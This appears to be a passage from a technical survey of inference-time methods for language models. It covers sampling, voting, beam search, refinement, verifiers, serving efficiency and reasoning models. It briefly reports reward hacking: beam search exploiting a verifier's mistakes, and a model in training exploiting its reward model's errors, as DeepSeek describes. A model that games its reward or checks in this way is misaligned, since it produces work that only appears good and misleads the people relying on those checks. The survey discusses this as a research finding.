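REBASE's gains in accuracy are small, about 7 to 13 problems out of 500, but with the 7B models it used less than a sixth of the compute. It helped on the harder problems (levels 3 to 5) and made little difference on the easier ones. MCTS did worse than plain sampling at every budget, and it often left solutions unfinished, which reduced the number of votes.

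The paper also concludes that small models often use compute more efficiently, and that Llemma-7B needs about half as much as Llemma-34B for similar accuracy. However, the compute figures appear to leave out the verifier. They imply that a solution from the 34B model takes 4.8 times as much compute as one from the 7B model, which is the ratio of their sizes, but the same large verifier had to process both models' solutions. If the verifier uses as much compute to read a token as a generator of its size uses to write one, the 7B model would need nearly 50% more compute than the 34B model once the verifier is included. This objection doesn't apply to majority voting, which needs no verifier, and it barely affects the comparison of REBASE with sampling from the same model.

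Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how the best method depends on the problem. They sampled 2,048 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Google's PaLM 2-S* and used the success rates to sort the problems into five levels of difficulty. They then compared best-of-N with step-level beam search, using budgets of up to 256 solutions. (Their version of best-of-N added up the scores of matching answers, as weighted voting does.)

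Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often worse at large ones. On the two easiest difficulty levels, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because it was exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Beam search was consistently better on the third and fourth levels, and no method made much progress on the fifth. A more elaborate search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring a step, generally did worst for a given amount of compute, consistent with the poor results for MCTS in *Inference Scaling Laws*.

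Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions by choosing the best method for each difficulty level. Their calculation leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest budget they tested. The fourfold saving therefore shows how much could be gained if predicting difficulty took little compute.

Another experiment compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger that answered only once. With total compute held equal, extra inference could help the smaller model beat the larger one on problems that the smaller model sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, spending the compute on pretraining worked better.

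### Revising an answer

Refinement starts with a draft y₀ and alternates between feedback z and revision y:

zₜ ~ h(x, earlier drafts and feedback), then yₜ ~ g(x, earlier drafts, all feedback so far)

Here h is the source of feedback and g is the reviser. Refinement is extrinsic when h uses information from outside the model, such as a compiler's error message, and intrinsic when the feedback comes only from the model itself.

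Refinement results differ sharply depending on whether the feedback comes from outside the model. Welleck and colleagues report successes in code generation when an interpreter, a compiler or a larger model supplies the feedback. For intrinsic refinement, they cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), which found that prompting a model to criticize and revise its own reasoning often brings no improvement. The likely cause is that models have difficulty telling whether their own answers are correct. Trained verifiers can have a similar problem. If a verifier marks a correct answer as wrong, it prompts the reviser to change it.

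According to the survey, refinement helps when the feedback adds reliable information. The most direct test of this is to remove the outside information and keep the rest of the method the same. Reflexion, a refinement method in which a model reflects on its failed attempts, produced little or no gain on programming tasks without code execution.

The kind of information matters too. Finlayson and colleagues use the toy task of generating the string "TAYLORSWIFT", with feedback that marks the wrong letters. A generator that picks letters uniformly at random needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average to get all 11 right at once. A reviser that keeps the correct letters and redraws the others needs fewer than 80 rounds. Best-of-N could use the same feedback only to rank complete strings. A compiler that points to the faulty line gives a reviser a similar advantage, though real errors are rarely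 as independent of one another as the letters in this task.

A model can also learn to revise its answers without receiving outside information at inference time. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* on sequences of wrong answers followed by a correct one. Its accuracy rose gradually over successive revisions, and a chain of revisions narrowly outperformed the same number of independent attempts. But the training sequences never showed a correct answer that should be left unchanged, and the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. At that rate, a model that is right half the time has to fix 38% of its wrong answers to maintain its accuracy, while one that is right 20% of the time has to fix only 9.5%. To address this problem, Snell and colleagues chose the best answer from the whole chain instead of always taking the last.

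A trained reviser may also learn to ignore the draft. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues identified this "behavior collapse" and reduced it with a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe, which achieved some self-correction without external feedback. So the reliable information can come from training as well as from a tool, but the reviser still has to learn when to use it.

### Tests with newer models

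A study of November 2026 shows how easily a comparison can credit the wrong part of a method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, used a benchmark in which a model plans disaster-response workflows from 26 software tools. They compared independent sampling with two methods built on tree search. One of these, CoT-tree, came from existing MCTS code with most of its reasoning operations switched off. The researchers then added a control that used CoT-tree's prompt but built no tree. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, about 240,000 tokens per task and 183 tasks, they counted how often each method found a correct workflow and how often majority voting returned it:

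| Method | Found | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 139 | 121 |
| CoT-tree | 153 | 131 |
| Independent sampling with CoT-tree's prompt | 154 | 129 |
| Search with five kinds of operation | 146 | 123 |

The prompt accounts for all of CoT-tree's advantage in finding correct workflows. CoT-tree's code sampled complete workflows without using earlier ones to guide later ones, so it was hardly a search. The method with five operations did adapt as it went, but it was not significantly better than independent sampling on GPT-4o-mini, and it found significantly fewer correct workflows on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. A 40-task pilot of search guided by a reward score also showed no significant gain.

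In each pool of candidates, voting failed to return a correct workflow on 18 to 34 tasks where one was available. Switching generation methods made less difference, changing the number of tasks with a correct workflow returned by at most 11. Additional samples mostly widened the gap between the number of tasks with a correct candidate and the number where voting returned one. For CoT-tree on GPT-4o-mini, voting reached its final total of 131 correct tasks after eight generations, while the number of tasks with a correct candidate kept rising, from 143 to 153. A verifier that knew the tools' specifications corrected 90 of the vote's mistakes but overturned 175 correct decisions.

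The study therefore supports the 2024 rankings only in part. MCTS-style search still looks like a less effective use of compute than sampling. Adding a verifier to the vote gave no advantage on this task, where the verifier had to recognize subtle errors in how information passed between tools. The study did not test REBASE, whose advantage depends on a good process reward model, so that result remains a finding about 2024 models on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B are both small, and larger models may be better at judging their own candidates.

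The gap between finding an answer and returning it also matters for research on training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, April 2026) studies how to pretrain a model that will answer each question many times. The usual guide is the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. The paper sets separate limits on training compute, 6ND, and inference compute per token, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples. By this measure, 70 samples from a model with 1 billion parameters use as much inference compute per token as one sample from a model with 70 billion.

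If the small model has a 5% chance of solving every problem, at least one of 70 samples will be correct 97% of the time. If it has a 10% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, its average is still 5%, but it can never solve more than half. Roberts and colleagues therefore modeled the spread of difficulty as well as the average. They fitted their scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. Under these laws, the best models are much smaller and trained on far more data than under the Chinchilla scaling laws. The researchers then trained such models, which did better than Chinchilla-sized ones both before and after fine-tuning.

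However, their measure counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. With a voting rule or verifier that misses some correct answers, extra samples help less and the case for a very small model is weaker. The forecasts for large training runs are also extrapolated from models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Settings and tasks

Uncertainty also comes from the choice of token-sampling method, which researchers have not settled. For OpenAI's code model Codex, the best temperature rose with the number of samples, presumably because a larger set benefits more from variety. In machine translation with minimum Bayes risk decoding, one comparison favored epsilon sampling, which drops tokens below a fixed probability. Many other studies give no reason for their settings. Google's mathematics model Minerva used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 for majority voting,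 and later researchers copied these values. Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and the top 20 tokens. A ranking of methods at one setting may not hold at another, particularly if one method gains more from varied samples.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that researchers should test the inference system as a whole, including the prompt, sampling settings, selection rule, verifier and stopping rule. They separate methods that extend a single answer, methods that choose among complete answers, and methods that divide compute among unfinished ones. Voting and best-of-N can be compared fairly on a shared pool of answers, which isolates the selection rule. REBASE needs its own full run because its scores change which answers the model generates. In August 2026, the group released 1,403,520 sampled attempts at competition mathematics and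 graduate-level questions to support such comparisons.

Controlled comparisons support conclusions only about the kinds of tasks they test. Sun, Wu, Snell and their colleagues all took their main results from the same 500 competition problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate benchmarks. At an accuracy near 50%, the choice of 500 problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and repeating the sampling on those problems does not reduce it. The voting experiments with GPT-3.5 used multiple-choice questions, and the planning study accepted only workflows that exactly matched an expert's. Chen, Davis and colleagues left chat, poems and essays for later work. Such tasks usually have no final answer to count, and people may disagree about which output is best.

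## What running systems show about speed, cost and trained reasoning

### Why parallel samples are cheap

Counts of tokens and operations don't measure time. People who run models care about latency (the time a user waits for a response) and throughput (the number of requests a system completes per second). The two often conflict. A server that waits to collect requests into a group completes more of them per second, but the user who sent the first request waits longer.

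Finlayson and colleagues model the time for an operation as the larger of two quantities:

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

A model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit form occupies 16 GB, and the processor has to read all of it to generate one token. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires about two operations per parameter, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The step is therefore memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units are idle almost all of the time while data is being read.

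If 64 samples are generated in one batch, the processor reads each weight from memory once per step and uses it for all of them. The arithmetic grows to about 1 millisecond, but the step still takes about 4.8 milliseconds. At these rates, arithmetic would not become the bottleneck until the batch reached about 300 samples.

Best-of-8 and three rounds of refinement generate similar numbers of tokens, but refinement takes about seven times as long. With 500-token solutions, best-of-8 needs 500 steps, or about 2.4 seconds, because the eight solutions are generated in parallel. Refinement needs 3,500 steps, or nearly 17 seconds, because each draft or piece of feedback can't start until the one before it is finished.

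Measurements support the advantage of batching. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, generated eight answers per question with two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and varied only how many answers each call produced. They ran 100 math word problems three times on A100 processors. Relative to a single call for all eight answers, the costs were:

| Schedule | Energy, Phi-3 | Energy, Qwen | Latency, Phi-3 | Latency, Qwen |
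|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 calls of 4 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| 4 calls of 2 | 2.71 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| 8 calls of 1 | 4.64 | 4.86 | 5.77 | 6.12 |

Latency in this table is the time within which 95% of questions finished. Running the calls one by one lowered Phi-3's average power from 178 to 140 watts, but the processor ran about six times as long. In a separate test, going from one answer to a batch of eight multiplied the energy per question by only 1.6 for Qwen and 2.0 for Phi-3. On 500 problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 69.8% and Phi-3's from 81.4% to 89.8%.

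These ratios come from a processor serving one question at a time. A busy commercial server can fill its batches with other users' requests, which should make separate calls less wasteful. Still, the number of samples alone is clearly a poor guide to the resources used. Kashaniyan and Jannesari checked six earlier studies of repeated sampling, including the one by Snell and colleagues, and none reported calls per question, answers per call or energy.

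### Storing and sharing earlier text

Memory limits the size of a batch. To generate a token, a model's attention layers compare it with every earlier token, using a "key" and a "value" vector that each layer computed for each of them. Keeping these vectors in a KV cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step, but the cache is large. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the example of OPT, a model with 13 billion parameters. It has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so one token takes up

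2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB

A text of 2,048 tokens needs about 1.6 GB of memory. On a processor with 40 GB, the model's weights leave room for only about seven such texts.

Earlier serving systems wasted much of that room because they reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible answer. Actual tokens filled only 20% to 38% of the cache. PagedAttention instead divides the cache into small blocks, which can lie anywhere in memory, and allocates them as the text grows. Parallel samples can also share the blocks that hold their prompt. Kwon and colleagues built this into the serving system vLLM and got two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency.

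Scattered blocks slow the attention computation. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that the paged version of one widely used attention program was up to 37% slower at processing prompts and up to 12% slower at generating tokens. Paging can still raise total throughput because it lets more requests run together.

Prefix sharing helps meta-generators in particular because their calls often begin with the same text. Welleck and colleagues point out that processing a shared prompt once divides the input tokens of best-of-N by N. For best-of-64 with a 2,000-token prompt, the model processes 2,000 prompt tokens instead of 128,000. Refinement with full history can also benefit. If each call adds to the end of the previous text, the cache already covers the earlier drafts, so the model avoids most of the input processing.

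RadixAttention extends this reuse to calls that arrive at different times. *SGLang* (2023), which introduced it, keeps caches after a request ends and arranges them in a tree, so that texts with the same opening share a branch. When memory runs out, it deletes the least recently used ends of branches first. It runs waiting requests with the longest stored openings first, which saves computation but can leave an unrelated request waiting indefinitely. It also speeds up output in strict formats such as JSON by adding several tokens at once where the format allows only one continuation. The complete system achieved up to 6.4 times the throughput of its competitors.

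Sharing storage does not stop a processor from reading the same prompt separately for every sample. Juravsky, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Hydragen*, removed this repetition. Attention produces a weighted average of value vectors, so one can compute it separately for the shared prompt and for a sample's own text, then combine the results exactly:

o = (Z₁·o₁ + Z₂·o₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂)

where o₁ and o₂ are the two averages and Z₁ and Z₂ are their total weights. The processor then reads the prompt's cache once for the whole batch. With a 13-billion-parameter code model, Hydragen reached up to 32 times vLLM's throughput. Lengthening the shared prompt from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens cost it less than 15% of its throughput, while vLLM lost over 90%. These are results for large batches with long shared prompts. With small batches or short texts, reading the weights takes most of the time and Hydragen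 helps little.

Stored vectors are harder to reuse when a program edits earlier text. For example, some chat services remove a model's reasoning from previous turns, so the text after the cut no longer matches the stored opening. *Context Language Models* (2026) modifies SGLang to reuse the stored vectors for the remaining text. This is an approximation, because a token's vectors depend on everything before it. The errors can compound when one edit moves many pieces.

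### How memory changes the best model size

The cost of reading the cache also affects the choice between a small model that generates a lot and a large one that generates less. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that earlier studies overrated small models by counting only arithmetic. Leaving out the prompt, their cost for N answers of L tokens is

N · [2PL + (r + I)·D·L²]

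P is the number of parameters, D the size of the cache per token, r a constant that depends on the attention design, and I the number of operations the hardware can do in the time it takes to move one unit of data. Doubling the length of an answer doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Small models save less on the second term because their caches are large for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5 GB cache, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters, but its cache is only 2.3 times as large, at 8 GB. In a big batch, one read of the weights serves all the samples, but each sample's cache has to be read separately.

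On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that it was best to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or more samples. For another family of models, the threshold was 7 billion. This approach reduced the computing resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The resource figures were calculated from a formula and the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip rather than measured in timed runs, and the repeated-sampling tests counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct.

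Roberts and colleagues, who counted only arithmetic in their compute formula, recommended nearly the opposite, small models trained on very large amounts of data. Answer length probably explains part of the disagreement. Roberts and colleagues tested short completions, which keep the cache small, while Sadhukhan and colleagues studied reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. The 14-billion threshold also depends on the attention design. Sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache, raised accuracy by more than 60 percentage points at some low budgets and by more than 5 at high ones.

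### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a single answer, which batching does not do, by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast draft model generates several tokens, and the large target model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for keeping or replacing the drafted tokens that leaves the target model's output distribution unchanged.

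Let p be the target model's probability for a drafted token and q the draft model's. The algorithm accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement from the excess of p over q:

p′(x) ∝ max(0, p(x) − q(x))

Suppose the target model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the draft model gives each 0.5. The algorithm always accepts A when the draft model produces it, which contributes 0.5 to A's total. It accepts B with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B's total. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it rejects B and replaces it with A, the only token that is more probable under the target model than under the draft model. The totals are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which match the target model's probabilities.

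In general, acceptance contributes min(p, q) to each token's probability, and replacement supplies the rest of p. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* wrongly gives p/q as the probability of rejecting a token when q exceeds p. The correct value is 1 − p/q. Rejecting with probability p/q in the example would produce B 30% of the time. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states the rule correctly.

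If each drafted token has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft has γ tokens, one pass of the target model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is 3.7 tokens instead of one, at the price of 63% more arithmetic. In practice the chance varies with position, and an early rejection wastes everything after it. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities that the draft survives to each position. If the chances for three tokens are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a pass yields 3.2 tokens on average; with the 0.6 first, it yields 2.6.

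Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. With a draft model of 77 million parameters, the method made ordinary sampling 2.6 times as fast on translation and 2.3 times as fast on summarization. A draft model ten times larger had more of its tokens accepted, but it was so much slower that the speedup on translation fell to 1.4 times.

These tests ran one request at a time. Parallel samples use the same idle capacity as speculative decoding, so speculative decoding helps less when the batch is already large. Finlayson and colleagues report that it can reduce throughput when texts are short but improves latency and throughput when they are long. With long texts, the processor has to wait for the caches to be read from memory, even in a large batch.

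### Search learned in training

Reasoning models come close to the learned search that the 2024 survey suggested might replace external search programs. In the fall 2025 lecture *Advanced Inference Strategies*, Welleck (2025) explains that such a model is trained to generate a thought z before its output y, and that both are sampled at inference time. Within the thought, the model can try alternatives and correct mistakes, so it may in principle "learn a search algorithm".

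The lecture divides inference strategies into two kinds. Voting, best-of-N and refinement generate multiple times, while chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models generate longer outputs. The 2025 survey of test-time scaling puts reasoning models in its "internal" category. In the 2024 survey's scheme, a reasoning model is just a generator that other programs can still call.

OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, show gains both from training a model to reason and from selecting among its answers externally. In September 2024 the company reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Voting over 64 samples raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, 19 points above the single-sample score.

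OpenAI did not disclose o1's size or the details of its training, and its plot of accuracy against test-time compute had no units on the compute axis. The results show that accuracy rose with compute, but not how much compute the gain required or how much of the 62-point lead over GPT-4o came from learned search rather than other changes in training. A commercial provider can also run several attempts and return only one, so a benchmark score may measure the model together with a hidden program that calls it.

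Users also lost some control over sampling. When OpenAI first offered o1 to programmers, it fixed the temperature and top-p at 1 and allowed one answer per request. This ruled out most of the token-level methods in the survey, but they could still call the model repeatedly and compare the answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about its reasoning model R1, whose weights it released in January 2025. Its report describes two unsuccessful attempts to use the survey's search methods in training. Process reward models were difficult to use because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and check, and because the model being trained could exploit the reward model's mistakes. Monte Carlo tree search faced far more possible continuations than in chess. Limiting their number left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and a good value model was hard to train.

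This is one team's experience, mainly with training, and the report explains it without giving measurements. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, and thought tree search could help at inference time if the value model was trained beforehand. Welleck's lecture uses DeepSeek's results to show that voting over 16 answers can still help models of this kind.

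Other teams have had more success in training models on what a search finds. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several systems that use tree search to produce good solutions and then train on them, so the search has a lasting effect on the model. They recommend search mainly for tasks with reliable checks, such as writing programs that can be tested. They say gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding are common on these tasks, but the comparison does not hold compute fixed.

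Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared two kinds of small model at equal compute. They trained the models on Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. One kind learned from complete records of a search, including its dead ends, and searched within a single long output. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, passing if any of them was right. The model that backtracked did better on Sudoku and worse on CountDown.

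On CountDown, the backtracking model was trained on records from a search program that solved only 57% of the puzzles, and it copied that program's way of searching. The other model found solutions with fewer mistakes. Training on shorter records, with one step left out, made the backtracking model roughly as good as the other model. Reinforcement learning also improved it considerably, because it could discover strategies that were not in the records. For the other model, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but made repeated attempts less effective. The study shows that learned search can lose to parallel sampling, but the models had only 17 million and 38 million parameters and both puzzles are easy to check, so it does not show how often this happens in large models.

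Models that reason at length also need a way to control that length. One method, budget forcing, inserts the word "wait" to make a model continue or a "final answer" marker to make it stop. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 (2025) is instead trained to follow a length limit given in the prompt, such as 2,000 tokens. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for violating the limit. The user can then set the amount of computation in the prompt, much as one chooses N in best-of-N. In an example from Welleck's lecture, L1 gets a problem wrong with 512 tokens and right with 3,600.

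For the same number of tokens, one long chain keeps the user waiting longer than many short answers generated in parallel. On the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, one chain of 20,000 tokens takes at least 95 seconds without speculative decoding. Forty parallel answers of 500 tokens each also total 20,000 tokens and could finish in under 3 seconds, but none of them can build on the others.
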